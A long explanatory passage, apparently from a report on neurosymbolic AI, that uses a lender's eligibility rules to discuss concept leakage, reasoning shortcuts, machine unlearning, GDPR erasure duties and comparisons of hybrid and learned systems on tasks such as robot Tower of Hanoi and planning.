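4. They wrote a new rule: a striped member of the horse family that is not black and white is not a zebra. The network satisfied it only to degree 0.09.
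5. They retrained the network for five iterations with the new rule as a constraint, using Logic Tensor Networks.

Afterwards, the network satisfied the new rule to degree 0.94. For the quagga, "zebra" was true to degree 0.08, while "striped member of the horse family" was still true to degree 0.97. The correction changed the conclusion but left the concepts intact. However, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do not report whether the network became worse at recognising other animals.

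The same method can also impose a policy. According to *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, earlier experiments added fairness rules to models that predicted income, credit risk and reoffending. One rule required the predicted default rates of two groups to be equal on average. The models met standard measures of fairness without losing accuracy.

In the quagga example, the degree of 0.94 depends on the classifier for "black and white". If this classifier had learned to detect grassland instead, the network could have satisfied the written rule and still misclassified the animals.

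### Concept leakage

A concept's score can carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called *leakage*. Suppose the lender trains all the readings jointly with the final decision, and past borrowers from one postcode often failed to repay. The network can reduce its training error by raising "credit file shows default" from 0.5 to 0.6 for applicants from that postcode. Eligibility falls from 0.36 to 0.29, and the credit file is recorded as the reason. An officer who corrects the reading removes the postcode's effect for that applicant, but has no reason from the record to look for it in other cases.

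Pugnana and colleagues avoid leakage by training the two parts independently. The second part never receives the first part's scores during training, so errors in the final answer can't change those scores. This reduces accuracy somewhat. Among the bird models, the jointly trained ones were about four percentage points more accurate, but Koh and colleagues note that joint training lets a model modify the concepts to improve its answers. Part of that advantage may therefore come from leakage.

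At the start of training, Steerling-8B used the labelled concepts in place of its own predictions. It used them half the time by the end of the main phase and not at all by the end of the final phase, because labels are not available in ordinary use. Madsen and colleagues also penalised overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but the overlap rose sharply late in the main phase, when the model was relying more on its own predictions and more of the text was hidden from it. They had not seen this in smaller trial runs.

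### Reasoning shortcuts

In a reasoning shortcut, the symbols have the wrong meanings, but the rules still produce the right answers. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If the only training labels are "stop" and "go", the network can represent every pedestrian as a red light, and the car will still stop correctly. If the developers then reuse the network in an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights, the vehicle will not stop for pedestrians.

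They also describe an extreme case in which the network receives three images of digits, and the only requirement is that its readings of the first two add up to its reading of the third. It can satisfy this by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. The standard digit-addition task excludes this solution by supplying the actual sum as a label.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) traces shortcuts to four conditions: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the structure of the network. The loan example can show how each one matters.

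The three symbols allow eight combinations of facts, and only one makes an applicant eligible. To match every past decision, a network has to give that combination the right symbols. The other seven all lead to "not eligible", so the network can give each of them any of those seven sets of symbols without changing a decision. Even if it always gives the same facts the same symbols, there are 7⁷ = 823,543 ways to fit the data perfectly, and only one of them gives the symbols their intended meanings.

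The other three conditions can reduce it:

| Training arrangement | Ways to fit every decision |
|---|---|
| One network sees the whole application and learns from eligibility alone | 823,543 |
| The same network also learns from a second decision that depends only on the court record | 6,912 |
| A separate network reads each document, and all eight combinations occur in the data | 1 |
| A separate network reads each document, but every court default also appears in the credit file | 2 |

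Separate networks help because a network that receives only payslips cannot use the court record to decide whether income is stable. In the last row, the data cause the problem. Whenever the court record gives a reason for refusal, the credit file gives one too, so the court network can classify every record as clean. This would do no harm until the lender stopped counting credit-file defaults and deleted the second rule. The system would then approve people with court defaults.

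Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built *rsbench*, a set of tests for this problem that includes arithmetic with digit images and driving decisions. It measures the accuracy of a network's concepts separately from that of its answers, and checks whether the network has merged several concepts into one. It also includes a program that counts the possible shortcuts in a task before training. They found that neither ordinary networks nor hybrids reliably learned good concepts. High accuracy on final answers is therefore weak evidence that a hybrid's concepts are right.

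### Remedies and their costs

Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable fix, but it gives up much of the advantage of training through rules. Marra and colleagues mention a less laborious option, in which pretrained language and vision models supply the concepts without manual labels. Any errors in those models' concepts can carry over into the new system.

A network can still learn the wrong meaning for a concept when its labels are correct. If a stable income and a large employer's letterhead always occur together in the labelled files, the labels do not train the network to distinguish them. Koh and colleagues tested a similar problem by pasting each species of bird onto its own type of background for training and changing the backgrounds for the test. The concept models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. Each concept occurs in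 several species, so it appeared against several backgrounds in training, which weakened the false connection but did not remove it.

Additional tasks take less work to add when the lender already has records of other decisions that use the same symbols. In the table above, one extra decision eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities but left 6,912. For the driving system, scenes from an emergency vehicle would separate pedestrians from red lights, but the developers would first have to think of that use. Separate networks are easy to set up when the court record and the credit file arrive as separate documents, but harder when a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same camera image.

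A developer can also leave the shortcuts in place and make the system express uncertainty about its symbols. *BEARS* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) does this by training several networks that all fit the known answers and rewarding them for differing on the concepts. Suppose half the lender's networks have learned the correct meanings and half have swapped "court record shows default" with "credit file shows default". For an applicant with a default only in the court record, the networks' average output is 0.5 for each symbol. But every network detects one default, so all of them still output "prior default".

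An officer would then see that the refusal is certain but that the system cannot identify which record it rests on. BEARS needs no extra concept labels, though it can show which ones would be most useful. The lender has to train and run several networks, and the symbols stay ambiguous until someone supplies those labels. If all the networks happen to learn the same shortcut, their agreement will wrongly suggest that they have learned the right concepts.

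### Effects on explanations, guarantees and interventions

The swap can make explanations misleading even when every decision is right. If an applicant has a default only in the court record, a network with swapped symbols reports one in the credit file instead. The solver correctly derives "prior default" and the lender refuses the loan. The derivation is faithful to the calculation, but an applicant who relies on the explanation will dispute the wrong record.

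An officer's accurate correction can turn a correct refusal into a wrong approval. The officer opens the credit file, finds no default and sets that reading to 0. The swapped network has already marked the court record as clean, so no default remains and the applicant becomes eligible.

A hard constraint would not stop this approval, because the solver now receives "prior default" as false. In the emergency vehicle, a shield that forbids driving on when "pedestrian" is true would never activate if the network classified every pedestrian as a red light.

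To find some of these faults, a clerk could label the symbols in a hundred old files from applicants with a default in only one of the two records, and compare the labels with the network's readings. A complete swap would show up within the first few files. A sample of that size could easily miss a shortcut that affects only an unusual kind of document. Koh and colleagues also warn that concept accuracy can look high on test files that share the training data's false connections. The lender should therefore include files from new sources, such as payslips from employers absent from the training data.

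## Deleting specified data and what was inferred from it

The lender uses old files about real people for training and for such checks, and some of those people may ask it to delete their data. Erasing the stored files is not enough, because traces of them can remain in the rule base and the network's weights.

### Retracting a fact from the rule base

The rule base is the easier of the two to clean, because a program can trace everything that depends on a fact. Jon Doyle described a way to do this in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). His program stores at least one *justification* for each belief. A justification lists which beliefs must be present and which must be absent. For the lender, the justification for "eligible" requires "income stable" to be present and "prior default" to be absent. "Prior default" has two justifications, one for each record, and either is enough.

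When someone withdraws a fact, the program re-examines the beliefs whose justifications mention it, then the beliefs that depend on those, and so on. Retraction can therefore add conclusions as well as remove them. For example, suppose an applicant has a stable income and a default recorded only in the credit file. Withdrawing that default removes the conclusion "prior default" and adds "eligible".

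Doyle's program marks a withdrawn belief as "out" but keeps it, with its justifications, so that it can restore the belief with little computation. Marking the belief "out" doesn't erase it, so a lender that had to delete the default for privacy reasons would also have to remove the stored entry.

Database researchers developed a method that deletes conclusions outright. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993) set out *delete-and-rederive* in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*:

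1. Delete the fact.
2. Delete every conclusion that has at least one derivation using something already deleted, and repeat until there are no more.
3. Restore each deleted conclusion that still follows from what remains, and repeat until there are no more.

If an applicant's default appears in both the credit file and the court record, deleting the credit-file entry removes "prior default" in step 2. Step 3 then restores it from the court record, so the lender still refuses the loan.

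It may seem wasteful to delete a conclusion and then put it back. The reason is that conclusions can support each other in a circle. Suppose the lender flags everyone on a fraud list, and also everyone who shares an address with a flagged person. Ana is on the list and lives with Ben, so Ben gets a flag. Ben's flag then gives Ana a second reason for hers. If Ana's entry on the list turns out to be a mistake, a program that only checks whether each flag still has some support would leave both in place. Delete-and-rederive removes both flags and finds nothing left from which to restore them. (Doyle's program also refuses circular support, and a stored provenance expression gives the same answer if the program sets the deleted fact to zero.)

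### When a missing record counts as a clean one

The same deletions have a less welcome effect on the applicant whose readings are 0.9 for "income stable", 0.2 for a court default and 0.5 for a credit-file default. Once a record is deleted, the solver has no fact supporting a default in it, so it treats the default as false.

| Deleted record | Prior default | Eligible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.36 |
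| Credit file | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Court record | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Both | 0 | 0.90 |

"Prior default" keeps whatever support the remaining record gives it. But deleting the credit file doubles the chance of eligibility to 0.72, which is above the lender's 0.7 threshold, so the system approves the loan. An officer who opened the credit file and found no default would get the same 0.72, but here nobody has checked. Applicants with bad credit files would have a good reason to request deletion.

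The lender needs a way to distinguish "no default" from "no record". The simplest is a gate that sends any application with a missing record to an officer. Another is to replace the missing reading with the usual rate of defaults. If 10% of applicants have a default in their credit file, eligibility becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65, and the case goes to an officer under the existing threshold.

### Why retraction does not reach the weights

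*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why nobody can simply subtract a file from a trained network. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so one file influences every later update, including those from other people's files. The program also draws the files in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Retraining without the file would therefore not produce a single "correct" network to compare against.

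Their definition of unlearning requires that training on a file and then unlearning it produce each possible network with the same probability as training without the file. Concept erasure has a different aim, which is to remove an attribute such as union membership for everyone while leaving the training files' other effects alone.

Retraining from scratch without the file meets the definition by construction and is easy to explain to the person who asked for the deletion. But to fulfill one request, a lender with 100,000 training files would have to process the other 99,999 again.

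### SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the retraining needed with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The lender splits its files at random into, say, 20 shards of 5,000 and trains a separate network on each, with no information passing between the networks. The system decides each case by a vote or an average of their outputs. When a borrower asks for deletion, the lender removes the file from its shard and retrains only that shard's network.

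The table gives the expected number of files to reprocess per training pass, using Bourtoule and colleagues' formulas. For K requests handled together, with N files and S shards, this number is N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

| Deletion requests | Full retraining | SISA, 20 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 | 4,999 |
| 10, one at a time | about 1,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| 10, in one batch | 99,990 | about 40,100 |
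| 60, in one batch | 99,940 | about 95,300 |

Ten requests fall in about eight of the 20 shards on average. Sixty fall in about 19, and sharding then saves almost no retraining.

Slicing reduces the work a bit further. Each network trains on one slice of its shard, then on two slices, and so on, and the lender stores the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last stored weights that had not used the deleted file. With ten slices, a request takes on average 70% of the work of retraining the shard, or about 3,500 files' worth. The expected speed-up from slicing never exceeds 1.5 times, however many slices there are.

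In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA made unlearning 4.63 times faster for eight requests on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and top-five accuracy fell by about 19 points because each network was trained on too few examples of each class. Starting from a network already trained on public images made the accuracy loss much smaller, with top-five accuracy falling by less than one point in a test with ten shards and 100 classes. The public images have to be ones that nobody will ask to delete.

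Those gains apply when deletion requests are rare, covering at most about 0.003% of the data in the larger tests. Bourtoule and colleagues cite figures from Google suggesting that real requests are much rarer. They also show that a company can save more by grouping the people most likely to request deletion into small shards. They warn that this could make the system less fair, since the people a model treats badly may be the ones who request deletion.

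SISA can also make the symbols less distinct in a hybrid that learns them from final decisions. If the networks for different shards learn different reasoning shortcuts, averaging their readings will mix different meanings of the same symbol, as in the BEARS example.

*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) classifies both SISA and full retraining as *exact* unlearning. *Approximate* unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights, and the result may differ somewhat from a retrained network.

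### Certified removal

Some approximate methods come with a proof that the difference is small. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced the standard guarantee. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, x the file to remove, and M the removal procedure. Removal is ε-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

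The numerator is the probability that training and then removing the file produces a model in T. The denominator is the probability that training without the file does. With ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, which is the definition Bourtoule and colleagues use. With ε = 0.1, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely after removal than after retraining without the file, so somebody who inspects the model learns very little about whether the file was ever there. A looser version allows the bound to fail with a small probability δ.

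The method changes the weights in one step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where w* is the trained model's weights, Δ is the removed file's contribution to the slope of the loss, and H is the curvature of the loss on the files that remain. A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it learns the average of three incomes, 1, 2 and 6 (in tens of thousands of pounds), by minimising half the sum of squared differences. The trained weight is 3. To remove the 6, the program computes Δ = 3 − 6 = −3. Each remaining file contributes 1 to the curvature, so H = 2. The new weight is 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, exactly the average of 1 and 2.

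The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the step leaves a small error that could reveal something about the deleted file. Training therefore adds a random term to the loss from the start, large enough to hide the error.

This works for linear models but does not extend directly to deep networks. Bourtoule and colleagues note that the approach handles nonlinear models only if most of the network is first trained on public data or with a privacy method that limits each file's effect. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that when a model has very many weights relative to the data, a single step needs so much noise that it damages what the model should keep, while two steps need far less noise.

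### Approximate unlearning in language models

Nobody retrains a large language model for each deletion request, and no certified method covers one as a whole. Developers instead use procedures without a guarantee. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested four common ones:

- *Gradient ascent* runs training in reverse, changing the weights to increase the error on the text to forget.
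- *Negative preference optimisation* makes that text less likely than it was under the original model, while limiting how far the new model drifts.
- The *task vector* method trains a copy of the model until it has memorised the text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.
- *Who's Harry Potter*, named after its first demonstration, uses a similar copy but leaves the weights alone. It lowers the probability of each token that the copy favours more than the original does.

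The early benchmarks tested whether a model could still produce the deleted material. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can train a model on all of them, apply an unlearning method to delete some, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. None of the methods tested came close to matching that second model. MUSE, from the same year, used news articles and Harry Potter books and added tests of privacy and of repeated deletion requests. Most of the methods stopped the model from reproducing the text, but they usually damaged its other abilities or left signs that it had been trained on the text.

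A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on other deleted facts. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, as companies routinely do to save memory, can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's abilities left 21% of the targeted knowledge in place, and that this rose to 83% after the weights were rounded in this way. The changes from unlearning were apparently so small that rounding removed most of them. A lender that unlearned a file this way would have to repeat its tests after every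 later change to the model.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if a method erased a fact completely, the model might still hold the other facts needed to derive it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still gives Xavier Ross as Wyatt's father and as Camila's husband, anyone can work out the deleted fact.

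Wu and colleagues call the stronger requirement *deep unlearning*. Let K be the facts in the model, R a set of rules, and U the facts that unlearning removed. The *deductive closure* Ω(K∖U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact if the fact is not in that closure.

Delete-and-rederive works forwards from a deleted fact to its conclusions, whereas deep unlearning works backwards from a conclusion to the premises that must be deleted. There may be more than one set of premises to choose from. If an applicant has a large loan and defaults in both records, "senior review" has two derivations, one through each record. Deleting the loan size breaks both derivations, since both use it, and so does deleting the defaults from both records. Each set is *minimal*, because restoring any member would let the conclusion be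 derived again.

Wu and colleagues define *recall* as the share of a minimal set that a method has removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. A method that removed only the court default would have a recall of 1/2, because it removed one of the records in the set of two. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside the chosen set that the model keeps. Finding the best set can take impractically long, so their program generates many minimal sets at random and uses the best of those.

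The researchers fine-tuned four language models on an invented family network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, and then tried to delete one relationship at a time. Across the 55 relationships tested, no method averaged 0.8 on both measures for any model. The best result at high recall came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which still lost 23% of the facts it should have kept. Deleting only the target fact was much easier. These models are now old, and the two larger ones did better than the two smaller ones, so newer models might do better.

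Results from 2026 suggest that the problem remains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B on facts about Harry Potter characters. Its method looks for chains of facts in the model that support the target, partly by examining the model's internal representations for names that its answers leave out. Another language model checks that each chain implies the target. The method then finds a *minimum cut*, the set of facts that breaks every chain found and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. For "senior review", if the confidences were 0.9 for the loan size, 0.3 for the court default and 0.4 for the credit-file default, the method would delete the two defaults, because their total of 0.7 is less than 0.9.

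The table shows their results with gradient ascent and 100 target facts. The forgetting score is 0 if the supporting chains are as strong as before and 1 if every chain is broken. "Nearby facts" is the share of related questions that the model answered the same way as before.

| Model | Facts unlearned | Forgetting score | Nearby facts | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
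| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Gemma's perfect forgetting score is meaningless because the procedure had ruined the model. The minimum cut avoided this but left many chains intact. On Qwen, it reduced retention of nearby facts by 14 percentage points compared with deleting the targets alone. Forgetting also became less effective with more targets. The forgetting score, averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

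The cut can break only the chains that the search has found. On Gemma, the search kept 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a reference graph built from the books kept 2,794. The forgetting score also comes from multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts, so it measures the model's answers, not what its weights contain. When training adjusted only a small set of added weights, three of the five methods gave negative scores when they unlearned the targets alone, meaning that, on average, the model had become more confident in the chains that led to the deleted facts.

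Family relationships follow strict rules, but most inferences about people don't. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticises tests based on fixed rules for this reason and uses a language model as an adversary that tries to infer the deleted fact from the remaining data. For example, a lender could delete a borrower's default but keep the unusually high interest rate on the next loan. No strict rule links the rate to a default, but a loan officer would probably guess that there had been one. Logic can identify the premises that make a deleted fact certain. When the remaining data only make it likely, someone has to decide what likelihood is acceptable.

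### Keeping data out of shared weights

Deletion is far easier if the system never mixes the data into weights that everything else depends on. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* calls removal trivial for a nearest-neighbour classifier. This kind of classifier stores its training examples and compares each new case with them, so deleting an example also removes its influence.

A *retrieval store* applies the same idea to language models. The model looks up relevant documents when it answers, and the operator can delete a document without retraining the model. In *SILO Language Models*, Min and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on text with few legal restrictions and put legally riskier text in a store. On subjects that the training text covered poorly, the store closed about 90% of the performance gap to a model trained on a much broader collection. After deleting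 a document, the operator still has to delete the search indexes, cached answers and summaries made from it, and check that the model did not learn the same facts in training.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, put each owner's data in a removable part of the model. It is a *mixture of experts*, a network with several alternative modules, called experts, in each layer and a router that chooses which of them process each token. It works as follows:

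1. The developers train an ordinary model with seven billion weights on public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert. The owner trains this expert and its row in the router on private data, while the public parts stay frozen. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts can later work together.
3. The developers combine the experts into one model by placing the router rows side by side.
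4. To withdraw a dataset, they drop its expert and its router row. Nobody has to retrain anything.

With seven added experts, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 across a wide range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Keeping the data separate lowered performance in a smaller version with three added experts, which averaged 47.8, while a model trained jointly on all the same data, with twice the computation, averaged 51.5. With equal computation and half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3.

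When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the score for writing news articles dropped and scores on other tasks changed little. The possible loss was small, because the full model scored 80.7 on news writing and the public model 76.0. Removing the mathematics expert would probably cause a larger drop, because the full model scored 48.5 on mathematics and the public model only 8.2.

A lender could use the design to withdraw a partner bank's files when a contract ends. It would not help much to delete one borrower's data, because it can only remove whole experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The guarantee also assumes the datasets don't overlap. If a news article in the removed dataset also appears in the public text, the article's influence stays.

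People can sometimes extract an expert's training data while the expert is in place. Shi and colleagues gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations nearly matched it. The rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert and 0.1% for a public model that had never trained on those documents. The public model presumably produced matches because some openings have only one likely continuation. For private data, they recommend training the expert with a method that formally limits what the expert can reveal about any one document.

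### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay. They need a ground, for example that the organisation no longer needs the data, that they have withdrawn the consent it relied on, or that it processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for data the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. An applicant therefore can't have an accurate, lawfully held record of a default erased just because it lowers their score.

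In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the right to erasure to credit records. The German agency SCHUFA kept entries about people's discharge from insolvency for three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. The court held that the agency could not keep the entries longer than the register did, and that the people concerned had a right to have them erased.

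Inferences can be personal data too. The same court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data, and by that reasoning the 0.36 is the applicant's personal data. Whether a network's weights are personal data is less settled. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, so requests can only concern the system's inputs and outputs.

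The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a more cautious view in *Opinion 28/2024* that December. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract the data from the model or obtain them through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Those means could plausibly include deducing a deleted fact from what the model still contains, although the opinion does not set a test for unlearning methods.

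According to the opinion, authorities can fine a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data, or order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission had already required the photo app company Everalbum in 2021 to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photographs. In March 2025, 32 European authorities began a coordinated review of how organisations handle erasure requests in general.

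### Past conclusions and the records that explain them

Deleting a record and its influence on the network changes future decisions but does not undo a refusal from last year. If the deleted default was false, the lender should reconsider the old application. If the default was accurate and the lender deleted it only because the time limit expired, the refusal may have been right at the time.

Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy system to revise its earlier answers when new information arrives and, in critical uses, to notify the people who received those answers. Article 19 of the GDPR imposes a narrower duty. An organisation that corrects or erases data must inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A lender that erased "prior default" from its records after sending it to a credit agency would have to notify the agency.

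The lender needs the provenance it recorded at the time to find the affected decisions, so it should search its logs before erasing them. Erasing the logs also weakens any later audit. Without the application file, an auditor can no longer check the network's readings, only what the rules inferred from them. Even that check requires the lender to keep the readings, which are also personal data.

The law contains the same conflict. The AI Act requires organisations to keep some logs, and the GDPR itself requires them to be able to show that they complied, including that they answered an erasure request. Article 17's exceptions allow the lender to keep what these duties require, but not the whole file in case it proves useful. A reasonable compromise is to store a reduced log away from the live system, with a code in place of the name, restricted access, and a fixed deletion date. If the lender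 can link the code back to the applicant, the log is not anonymous and the GDPR still applies to it.

A court can also order an organisation to keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chatbot outputs, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order covered new outputs until that September.

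## What hybrid systems gain and lose in capability

Named symbols, written rules and detailed logs make the lender's system easier to control, but they take work to build and keep up to date. That work is easier to justify if a hybrid also makes better decisions than a purely learned system. Many papers compare the two, but the people who run the comparison have often built the hybrid themselves.

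### The Tufts robot study

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) at Tufts University had a simulated robot arm play a version of the Tower of Hanoi. The arm has to move a stack of blocks from the left of a table to the right, one at a time, with a spare area in the middle. It may never put a larger block on a smaller one. Three blocks take at least seven moves, and four take at least fifteen.

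The learned system was π0, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written command into arm movements. Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two copies on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. One copy received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received a correct plan one step at a time, in commands such as "Pick the blue block".

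The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking and never saw a game. It works as follows:

1. People label the situations before and after each demonstrated move.
2. From these labelled transitions, a solver infers a set of symbols and actions, including the conditions under which each action is possible.
3. The user gives the starting position and the goal. A classical planner, which is a search program that needs no training, finds a sequence of actions between them.
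4. An object detector estimates where the blocks are, and a separate network for each action moves the arm.

| | Hybrid | π0, one command | π0, given the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves completed | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block games won | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block games won | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
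| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Duggan and colleagues report that the figures are averages over 50 attempts, although 95% of 50 is not a whole number. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The hybrid seems to have won at three blocks mainly because it moved the arm more accurately, rather than because of its planning. A system that completes 87% of single moves should win about 38% of seven-move games (0.87⁷) even if it plans perfectly, and π0 won 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid and 3% for the copy with the plan, also close to the results. It treats the moves as independent, which is only roughly true, because many of π0's failures came early in the game. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements, with the arm repeatedly missing a block.

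With four blocks, however, π0 should have won 12% of games by the same calculation, or about six in 50, but it won none. Both copies tended to carry the first block to the right-hand area, which is correct with three blocks and wrong with four. The copy with the plan did this even though its instructions named the middle area.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats the study as support for Apple's earlier finding that language models break down on larger Hanoi puzzles. The four-block games partly fit that reading. But when a robot already has the right plan, its failures in three-block games are not failures of reasoning.

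The energy difference is harder to dismiss, since fine-tuning π0 took about 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid. Dividing the energy per attempt by the success rate gives about 23 kJ per three-block game won for π0 and 0.9 kJ for the hybrid. These figures leave out π0's original training, which also serves many other tasks. A factory with one fixed task would have little reason to spend the extra energy on a more general model. But a company that wanted one robot for hundreds of tasks would, if it used the hybrid, have to label transitions and train new skills for each task.

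The hybrid also had help that π0 did not. The solver inferred the rule about larger and smaller blocks from a set of feasible transitions that people had labelled. Engineers gave each skill only the positions of the relevant blocks relative to the gripper, which probably made precise movements easier to learn. Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built.

Better training might close much of the three-block gap. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (September 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a different learned robot model's success on a standard set of multi-step tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%, with similar gains on other sets. Those tasks do not test whether a robot can handle a longer version of a puzzle than the one it trained on, and more demonstrations alone may not be enough for that. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which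 introduced the method behind the Tufts hybrid, found that its learned baselines failed the Tower of Hanoi completely even with 500 full demonstrations.

### Learned systems on tasks that seemed to need rules

Learned systems have improved quickly on some puzzles that seem well suited to explicit rules. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Many early solvers for this kind of puzzle searched for a short program that reproduced the examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

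The second figure comes from the company that sells the model, but even a much lower one would have been a large advance in 16 months. It shows that a system can do well on such puzzles without hand-written rules. But a higher score doesn't explain how the model finds its answers or give people a new way to restrict or correct them.

Planning used to be a standard example of what language models could not do, but in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-established classical planner. The language models did worse when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless strings. This renaming doesn't change the problem for LAMA, which makes no use of what the names mean. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still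 call language models' reasoning about mathematical and symbolic truths brittle and unreliable, but they cite a 2022 study, which predates these models.

Duggan and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as a planner. They gave it photographs of the starting position and the goal, and the rules of the game. It produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 cases and an invalid one in the rest, taking about a minute each time. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. The comparison with the hybrid's planner is not quite fair, because GPT-5 had to interpret photographs while the planner received symbols. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so a current model might well do better.

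A planner given a correct description does not return an invalid plan, which is useful even when a language model is right most of the time. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model only has to collect the facts relevant to a household task and write them as a formal planning problem, which a planner then solves. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one household simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. It did much better than models that chose actions directly from images or reasoned in words, and small models with the planner were more reliable than much larger ones without it. The method requires a list of actions whose effects are known in advance, which is often unavailable outside a simulator, for example in a real kitchen.

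Problem size is another reason to keep a solver. Marra and colleagues point to SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of true/false conditions can all hold together and can handle problems with millions of variables. The lender's policy has only three rules, and a current language model would very likely apply them correctly to almost every file, so a solver would add little accuracy. The lender would use one so that it could predict exactly what deleting a rule would do.

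### Generators and checkers in mathematics

Learned and symbolic parts work together especially well in mathematics, because finding a proof is hard but checking one can be mechanical. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, has a symbolic engine that derives everything it can from a geometry problem. If that does not yield a proof, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the engine tries again.

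In *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*, Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of their system, AlphaGeometry, separately on 30 olympiad problems. The deduction engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with handwritten rules for choosing additions to the diagram, and 25 with the language model. GPT-4 alone solved none. The combination clearly beat both of its parts, though GPT-4 is now a very old model.

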